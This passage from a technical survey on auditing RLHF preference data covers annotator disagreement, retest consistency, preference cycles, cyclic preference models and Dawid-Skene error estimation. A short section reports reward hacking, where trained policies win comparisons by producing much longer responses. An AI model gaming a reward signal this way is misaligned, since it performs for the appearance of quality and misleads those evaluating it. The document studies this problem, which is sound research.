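The researchers tested whether the models could identify pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random undivided one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a standard Bradley-Terry model reached 0.458 when closer scores were taken as a sign of division, while the distributional model reached 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the best Bradley-Terry model reached 0.489 and the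 distributional model reached 0.582, but a related model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. The best distributional model on each dataset therefore beat the Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16.

That is an improvement from slightly worse than guessing to somewhat better. Even the best of these models would rank a divided pair below an undivided one about 35% of the time. An auditor could still use such a model to decide which pairs to read first. When the researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, by predicted divisiveness, 21 of the top 50 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. But the model predicts disagreement of any kind, so the auditor still has to work out the cause.

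### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeated labels allow an auditor to divide disagreement into two parts. Let $B$ be the agreement rate between two different annotators, and $R$ the share of repeated pairs on which one annotator makes the same choice both times. Then

$$1 - B = (1 - R) + (R - B), \qquad R - B = 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(p_{ij})\big],$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ picks the first response in pair $i$. If $R$ is 80% and $B$ is 70% on the same pairs, two people disagree 30% of the time. Of those 30 points, 20 come from instability within each person and 10 from lasting differences between people. The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember their first answers and that their leanings haven't changed. Remembering would raise $R$ and make taste look more important than it is.

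Good retest data on pairwise choices is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which reported the 68% repeat rate cited earlier, also divides its 75 comparisons by the strength of the original preference. People chose the same response again in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it "slightly better", and in 74% of the other 46. The 59% rate has a margin of error of about ±18 points, so it is compatible with random choice, and only ten people took part. The researchers still considered it low enough to exclude those pairs and test their models only on the "much better" ones. If each person has a settled preference and makes independent errors, a 68% repeat rate implies an error rate of 20%.

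Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose four consistency checks. Three of them compare an annotator's answers under two conditions that shouldn't matter:

$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\big].$$

Here $r_a(x,c)$ is annotator $a$'s answer to item $x$ under condition $c$, and $X$ is the set of repeated items. The conditions differ only in time for temporal consistency, in wording but not meaning for framing consistency, and in the order of the two responses for order consistency. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points count as equal. The fourth check, cross-item consistency, measures the correlation between an annotator's answers to different items about the same value.

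An annotator who always picks the response on the left will pass every temporal check that repeats a pair in its original order and fail every order check that reverses it. An auditor should therefore repeat some pairs in each order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* uses a stricter design that also includes catch items, pairs of identical responses that test whether annotators are paying attention. Its annotators rated pairs on a five-point scale and later saw some again in reverse order, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Preference labels would probably be less stable, because those annotators were rating how similar two responses were, which doesn't depend on their order.

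Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats is enough to catch someone who guesses, since a guesser has less than a 1% chance of matching 16 or more of 20 earlier choices, but too few for finer distinctions. An observed consistency of 80% on 20 repeats has a margin of about ±18 points. Pooling the repeats across annotators gives a much more precise estimate of consistency for the dataset as a whole.

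### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a slider. In *PluriHarms* (2026), US annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The team used an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space, to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

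Both percentages should be read with caution. An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff, but over 43,933 pairs. This larger set may include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. The median annotator's inconsistency rate of 56.4%, mentioned earlier as "more than half", is close to 54.9% and may have the same problem. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower percentage, only 65 had identical responses.

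The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one of these, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks about students' personal details. By my count from the appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are rating differences in the direction the researchers expected.

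The clearest evidence of framing effects comes from the other three pairs, which ask for the same thing in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons on these pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In a follow-up survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts, but that is only two of 15 people.

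For the temporal check, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They sorted these by the likely reason for the change:

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | the same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgment made on the spot | 14 (32%) | a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | improve the question |
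| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | a reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | keep as training data |

These cases show that ratings of identical text can change a great deal, but not how often they do. The researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded the repeats that people scored consistently. The categories are also the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide the category.

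Some of the 44 cases may not be separate occasions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains that after the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses sampled from the same model, so short replies could easily be identical and appear side by side. One published case is a reply about "tips on better investing your money", which is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, possibly because a participant left the slider in the middle. In opening turns, participants compared up to four models, so a response's score may have depended on the responses shown next to it.

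### From unstable ratings to preference labels

A change in ratings affects a preference label only if it changes which response scores higher. Someone who later scores everything 20 points higher will still produce the same labels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their ratings at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Instability in ratings therefore probably overstates instability in pairwise labels, although the retest above suggests that pairwise labels are also far from stable.

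*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had each of them talk to four models, then rate and rank the conversations. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, though participants answered both questions in the same session. Their general principles seemed steadier, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. However, it is easier to agree with one's own earlier statement than to make the same choice again without seeing the first one.

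The study also tested whether training on PRISM's labels improved a model. In 28.5% of trials, participants' favorite first response came from a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, compared with 22.0% for the same model without that training. So the labels contained a signal despite their noise, although longer responses explain much of the advantage. A version personalized to each participant did only slightly better, at 31.8%. Personalization might have helped more if lasting differences in taste caused most of the disagreement in PRISM, but the dataset has only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes.

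### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the data in a particular direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the annotator's ratings}}.$$

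Less consistent annotators, those with higher ratios, gave lower harm ratings on average (r = −0.65). The less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so screening people by background would not help.

However, this ratio compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who correctly scores a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high will raise the ratio. A ceiling effect could also explain part of the correlation. Suppose two annotators agree on which prompts are worse, but one rates three prompts in a theme 30, 60 and 90, while the other rates all three 100. The stricter annotator's ratings don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is zero. Dividing by the annotator's overall variance doesn't remove the effect, because harmless prompts elsewhere keep that variance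 high.

The researchers then simulated majority votes with five annotators per prompt, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives the result as counts, with 17 prompts flipping when only the more consistent half of annotators votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. Some of this change probably comes from the smaller pool of voters, and a comparison with random halves would show how much.

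If the correlation is partly a ceiling effect, the filter also removes lenient people and keeps strict ones. A developer may want this for safety data, but it is a choice about standards rather than a neutral cleanup. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels this way improves reward models, so the ratio's predictive validity has yet to be demonstrated.

### Consistent annotators with a different question in mind

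An annotator can pass all four checks and still apply the wrong criterion. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will give the same answers next week, with reworded prompts, or with the responses in reverse order. If the developer meant "informative", those labels are reliable but not valid, and a filter based on consistency would keep them all.

To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reach their judgments, and testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups of annotators respond differently to an item even though they are alike on the quality being measured. It takes less work to ask for separate judgments of accuracy, tone and completeness alongside the overall choice, then check which best predicts each annotator's choices.

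Asking people in advance what they value is a poor substitute for studying their choices. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities mattered to them in general, and later why they had chosen particular responses. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. The researchers note that differences between the tasks may partly explain this, but an auditor shouldn't assume that people's questionnaire answers match what they reward in practice.

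### Shifts in an annotator's state

Annotators' judgments may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress or read a lot of distressing material may come to favor responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If many annotators share the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction.

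Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating response by δ. The overall probability becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $f$ = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This shift would barely change agreement rates, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove it, as with other shared biases. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the new probability exactly scores the validating response 0.12 higher. After policy training with β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the response's odds by about 3.3.

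These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in preference data. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where journalists and researchers have documented repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. We don't yet know whether people who compare chatbot responses work under similar conditions, or whether those conditions affect their choices.

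The proposed audit examines trained models rather than labels. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and samples at least five responses to each prompt. Software then measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers relative to practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, validation will rise mainly on distressing prompts, whereas general training for warmth should raise it on all prompts.

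Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not run this audit. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's DPO data, so the pilot cannot show what stress does to human annotators. It would test only whether the measurements are reliable and can distinguish the models.

An auditor with timestamps and annotator identifiers could test the hypothesis more directly, before any training. If it is right, annotators' choices will drift during a session, especially after many distressing prompts, even when the auditor accounts for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. Showing annotators some pairs early in a session and again near the end would make the test stronger, because random slips should change their choices in both directions, while a shift in state should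 move them mostly toward the same kind of response.

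## Cycles in preferences

Agreement rates and retests compare two labels on the same pair of responses. An auditor can also check labels on different pairs against each other. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to B and B to C. Preferring C to A, rather than A to C, would complete a cycle. Preferences are transitive if they contain no cycles.

A reward model gives each response one score, so the preferences it predicts are always transitive. It cannot score A above B, B above C and C above A, so its scores will contradict at least one of the three labels in such a cycle.

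People don't always make the same choice, so researchers also define transitivity for probabilities. Let $P(A \succ B)$ be the probability that a label favors A over B, and suppose that $P(A \succ B)$ and $P(B \succ C)$ are both at least one half. Weak and strong stochastic transitivity then require

$$\text{weak: } P(A \succ C) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{strong: } P(A \succ C) \geq \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}.$$

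The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than either, because it requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If 75% of labels favor A over B and 75% favor B over C, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The odds of A over C must then be 9 to 1, which means 90% of labels favor A.

### Consistent raters with a cyclic majority

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters who score three responses:

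| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |

Three raters can each have a clear order of preference among A, B and C, yet two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Retesting these raters would not reveal inconsistencies, because the cycle comes from their different tastes. An auditor should therefore count cycles within each rater's labels separately from cycles in the majority vote.

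*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair is tied, a reward model can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority vote has no cycle. Without cycles, the vote puts the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order will match it. The auditor needs to check only groups of three, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

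When majority preferences are cyclic, a reward model's scores depend on which pairs are in the dataset. If all three pairs in the example are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. If the dataset lacks comparisons between A and C, the model learns odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although only a third do.

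The frequency of majority cycles is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues estimate that they occur in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six orders of three responses. They also prove a result for the Luce model, in which a labeler ranks responses by picking them one at a time with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If at least three labelers each draw a ranking from this model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But under the same model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly, which rules out cycles. The near-certain cycles therefore come from asking a limited panel about many closely matched responses, so the theorem is weak evidence that people's underlying preferences are cyclic.

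### How many cycles random error produces

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each of the three labels is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. One kind of cycle appears when only the label on A and C is wrong. The other appears when that label is right and the other two are wrong. The total probability is

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

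Two annotators who each err with probability ε disagree on a pair with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the cycle rate is half the disagreement rate. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs in the summarization project. At that rate, 13.5% of triples would be cyclic even though the true order is transitive. Coin flips would make 25% of triples cyclic.

Errors are usually less likely when two responses differ greatly in quality. If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths of 9, 3 and 1, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The cycle rate is then

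$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 = 11.25\%.$$

Under Bradley-Terry with independent labels, the cycle rate never exceeds half the average disagreement rate on the same pairs, which would be 15.5% here. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the values of $p(1-p)$ for the three pairs, where $p$ is the probability that a label favors a given response, then the cycle rate is $2\sqrt{v_1 v_2 v_3}$. This is at most their average because none of them exceeds 1/4. A cycle rate clearly above half the disagreement rate is therefore evidence of real intransitivity, though a lower rate doesn't rule it out.

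The baseline has to match the way the labels were collected. In the three-rater example, if a randomly chosen rater labels each pair, 33% of triples will be cyclic. Two raters disagree 44% of the time, so the baseline is half that, 22%, and the excess is 11 points. If one rater labels all three pairs, there will be no cycles. For labels from a single person, the baseline is half the rate at which that person changes a choice on a repeat. In the retest described earlier, people changed 32% of their choices, so up to 16% of one person's triples could be cyclic because of this instability alone.

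A cycle doesn't show which of its labels is wrong. With an error rate of 16% on every pair, 39% of the labels in cyclic triples would be wrong, so those labels are good candidates for relabeling. But if each prompt has only three responses, no more than a third of all wrong labels fall in cyclic triples, because most errors turn one consistent order into another. If the true order is A, B, C and only the label on A and B is wrong, the order becomes B, A, C.

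### What data the test needs

An auditor can look for cycles only if the dataset has at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate comparison of every pair. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't be tested. Rankings can't be tested either, because a person who puts responses in order cannot record a cycle, and the same is true of ratings like those in PRISM and HelpSteer2. Averages of several people's ratings are also transitive, but majority votes derived from those ratings may contain cycles.

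New comparisons can fill the gap, but they measure the preferences of whoever makes them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for cycles by having LLaMA 3 models compare responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose original labels are ratings. Any cycles found this way are in the LLaMA 3 models' judgments, not in the original ratings.

The auditor can sample prompts with three responses each and have two people independently label every pair. Comparisons from the same prompt should be far apart in the session so that annotators don't remember their earlier choices. The auditor can then count cycles in the first set of labels and use the disagreement between the two sets as the baseline. With 400 triples, this takes 2,400 labels and gives a margin of error of about ±3.3 points on a cycle rate of 13.5%. The auditor could then detect an excess of five points, but not of one or two.

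### Kendall's coefficient and the cyclic part

For more than three responses, the standard measure is Kendall's coefficient of consistence, ζ. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend it as a check on model judges before anyone relies on their rankings. If $n$ responses have all been compared in pairs and response $i$ wins $s_i$ times, the number of cyclic triples is

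$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

The sum counts the transitive triples, since each has exactly one response that beats the other two. The largest possible number of cyclic triples, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$. Suppose five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the ten triples, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are transitive and 2 are cyclic. The maximum is 5, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

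This coefficient depends heavily on the number of responses. If preferences are coin flips, ζ averages 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and about 0.09 with thirty. For an audit, the share of cyclic triples is easier to interpret, because the auditor can compare it directly with the noise baseline. It also works when some comparisons are missing. If annotators label a random 40% of pairs, only 6.4% of triples will be complete, but Pokharel and colleagues show that these give an unbiased estimate of the share.

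Counting cycles ignores the strength of the preferences. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preference strengths into a transitive part, which is a difference between scores, and a cyclic part. The same split works for log-odds. If $\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds of preferring A to B, the cyclic part for three responses is

$$c = \frac{\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} - \ell_{AC}}{3}.$$

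The table shows how $c$ changes if 75% of labels favor A over B and 75% favor B over C:

| Labels favoring A over C | Strictest condition that holds | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Bradley-Terry | 0 |
| 80% | strong stochastic transitivity | 0.27 |
| 60% | weak stochastic transitivity | 0.60 |
| 40% | none: the majority is cyclic | 0.87 |

The middle two rows contain no majority cycle, but a Bradley-Terry model still can't fit them exactly. Telling most of these rows apart takes more than ten labels per pair, because with ten the standard error of $c$ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

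### Measured cycle rates

Nobody seems to have published a cycle rate for people comparing chatbot responses. The available rates for such responses come from language models acting as judges. Psychologists have studied intransitive human choices in other settings for decades, and Singh and Davidov note that researchers still debate how common these choices are.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges of responses to the prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the three models being compared were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%.

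Xu and colleagues do not compare these rates with the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that baseline, and on more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three choices depended on which response came first, so its cycles probably occur because it cannot tell the responses apart. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles occurred on prompts where all three choices stayed the same when the order of the responses changed, which is better evidence of real intransitivity. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo's criteria may shift from pair to pair when responses are similar, as in rock-paper-scissors.

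Cycles can disappear when an auditor aggregates results across prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates of 20 models contained no cycle, even though individual prompts did produce cycles.

A low overall rate can also hide clusters of cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), judges compared the outputs of eight systems on 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. A rate of 4.1% is an average of 2.3 cycles per document, and at most half of the documents had any, so the cycles must be concentrated. On the worst document, 17 of one judge's 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the judge's choices there may have been random. None of these rates are corrected for random error.

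*Who can we trust?* (2026) also supports the idea that cycles mostly measure noise. Among model judges evaluating summaries, a learned estimate of each judge's reliability correlated at 0.90 with the share of its triples without cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open models to prioritize people for housing or emergency care, and compared these judges with a baseline of random error, a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores. In the baseline, the cycle rate falls quickly as the number of cases grows. The judges' rates stayed roughly constant, so the researchers conclude that the judges' errors do not follow this model.

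That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. The researchers varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one pool. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the pool, so the expected cycle rate would stay constant whatever process produced the labels. In the baseline, adding cases widens the range of quality, which makes most comparisons easier. A baseline built from repeated comparisons of the same pairs would avoid this problem.

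Their results show that a judge with fewer cycles can still produce less repeatable rankings. On all four datasets, the Llama judge had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen judge produced the most similar rankings when the process was run twice.

### Preference models that allow cycles

If real preferences are cyclic, one remedy is to replace the reward model with a preference model, as Munos and colleagues do. A preference model reads both responses together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-rater example, this policy produces A, B and C equally often. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward could settle on a single response, and a small change in the mix of raters could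 change which one.

Comparing every pair is slow when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a faster alternative, the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a vector. In its simplest form, the responses are points on a circle, and the log-odds of preferring one to another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

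To test the General Preference Model, Zhang and colleagues constructed four sets of cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three labels in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry result was almost inevitable. Because the cycles were constructed, the experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that annotators' labels contain them.

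Gains on ordinary preference data are less clear. On RewardBench, the General Preference Model beat Bradley-Terry by 7.44 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 1.34 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage on the newer RewardBench 2. With the larger base model, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10% and the best General Preference Model scored 70.08%.

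Huang and colleagues' own model, which adds a cyclic term to an ordinary reward, beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with the smaller base model and 0.85 with the larger. These gains may not come from cycles either. The model's theory requires the vectors in the cyclic term to average zero, but in the trained model they did not, and the researchers acknowledge that the term may also capture transitive preferences.

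### Cycles and reward hacking

A preference model that can represent cycles can evidently still reward length. Zhang and colleagues compared one such model, the General Preference Model, with Bradley-Terry in four settings, using two sizes of preference model and two training methods. After three rounds of training, policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But their responses were 17% to 65% longer, and their length-corrected win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower. These results give some reason to doubt Munos and colleagues' suggestion that optimizing preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking.

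It is unknown whether datasets with more cycles lead to more reward hacking, because none of these studies tests this. *ELSPR* (2025) comes closest, since it filters non-transitive preferences out of training data, but it trains judges rather than policies.

Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. In the earlier example of two annotation teams, the team that always picks the longer response would produce no cycles, because length puts responses in a single order. The team that judges accuracy but errs on a random 30% of pairs would produce cycles in 21% of triples. A filter based on cycles would therefore favor the first team's labels, which would train a reward model to prefer longer responses.

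## Estimating how many labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, range from about 18% to 39%. These estimates are based on different methods and different assumptions about what makes a preference label wrong.

### What makes a label wrong

If a pair has no correct answer, an auditor has to compare its label with another judgment. The simplest is the annotators' majority vote, but that counts every minority taste as an error. Another is an expert's choice, but experts can disagree too, as OpenAI's researchers did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

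A third standard is the written instructions. Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But it didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Those labels went against the instructions, yet a second crowd worker might well have chosen the same ones.

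The fourth standard is the annotator's own considered view. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and explained each label. In a second round they reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Two different labels on the same item can both pass this test, so honest disagreement doesn't count as error. An auditor of preference data could ask for a one-sentence reason with each choice and later ask the annotator whether they still accept it. This would still miss mistakes the annotator can't recognize, such as those based on a false belief.

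### Four patterns of error

Whichever standard the auditor picks, the same error rate can come from very different patterns. In each row of this table, 16% of labels are wrong:

| Error rate | Example | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | every label has a 16% chance of being wrong | 73% |
| Depends on the annotator | 68% of annotators are always right and 32% guess | 73% |
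| Depends on the pair | everyone is right on 68% of pairs and guesses on 32% | 84% |
| Favors a trait | everyone is right when the longer response is better (70% of pairs), but wrong 53% of the time when it is worse | 85% |

The agreement rate cannot distinguish the first two patterns, and it barely distinguishes the last two. If the auditor knows who gave each label, the second pattern is easy to spot because some annotators agree with their colleagues much less than others do. To detect the fourth pattern, systematic bias, the auditor has to compare error rates between pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where it is worse, which requires some independent judgment of which response is better.

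Methods that let the error rate vary between pairs can still miss systematic bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the gap between the model's own scores for the two responses. Swapping the two responses changes none of these features, so the method can learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the mistakes favor the longer response.

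### The Dawid-Skene method

When several annotators label the same pairs, an auditor can estimate each person's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method, originally for medical records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It alternates between estimating each annotator's accuracy from the current best guess at the right answers and using those accuracy estimates to improve the guess.

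Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label five pairs, with the responses in random order. The last three columns give the probability that the majority's choice is right:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Vote share | After one reweighting | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | first | first | second | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| 3 | second | second | first | 67% | 85% | 94% |
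| 4 | second | second | second | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 5 | first | second | second | 67% | 74% | 74% |

The method first sets each response's probability of being right to the share of annotators who chose it. On pair 2, two of three annotators chose the first response, so its probability starts at 67%. An annotator's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the responses he or she chose. For Ana this is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1/3)/5, or 73%. It is 80% for Ben and 67% for Cleo.

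Next, the method weights each vote by the annotator's accuracy. If $a_j$ is the accuracy of annotator $j$ and $q_i$ is the probability that the first response in pair $i$ is better, then

$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \prod_{j \text{ chose first}} \frac{a_j}{1-a_j} \;\Bigg/ \prod_{j \text{ chose second}} \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}.$$

Ana's vote multiplies the odds in favor of her choice by 2.75, Ben's by 4 and Cleo's by 2. On pair 2, the odds in favor of the first response are 2.75 × 4 / 2 = 5.5, a probability of 85%. On pair 5, the odds in favor of the second are 4 × 2 / 2.75 = 2.9, a probability of 74%. The new probabilities change the estimated accuracies to 77%, 87% and 59%, and the cycle repeats.

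If the method continues, the accuracies settle at 80%, 100% and 60%. Ben was always in the majority, so the method treats him as infallible and marks only the three minority votes as wrong. Five pairs are too few to improve on a simple majority. With more data, the weights can overturn a majority. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time carries a factor of 9, while two opposing votes from people who are right 70% of the time carry a combined factor of only 5.4.

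*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this simplest version of the method the one-coin model because each annotator has a single accuracy. The full version gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can detect someone who favors whichever response comes first. It still ignores that some items are harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out.

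### Two annotators with the same bias

The method's key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that annotators' responses are independent of each other once the true answer is known. With three annotators, this assumption is strong enough to determine everyone's error rate from agreement alone. If $A_{jk}$ is the agreement rate between annotators $j$ and $k$, and $m_{jk} = 2A_{jk} - 1$, then

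$$1 - 2\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}},$$

as long as all three are right more often than not. The same formula gives the other two error rates if the annotators trade places.

Suppose two members of the hurried team always pick the longer response, which makes them wrong on 30% of pairs. A third annotator judges accuracy and is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree with each other, and the third agrees with each of them 66% of the time.

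| | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First length-picker | 0% | 30% |
| Second length-picker | 0% | 30% |
| Annotator who judges accuracy | 34% | 10% |

The method would ignore the only annotator who followed the instructions, and more pairs wouldn't correct this.

Language models that act as annotators often share errors. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

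$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

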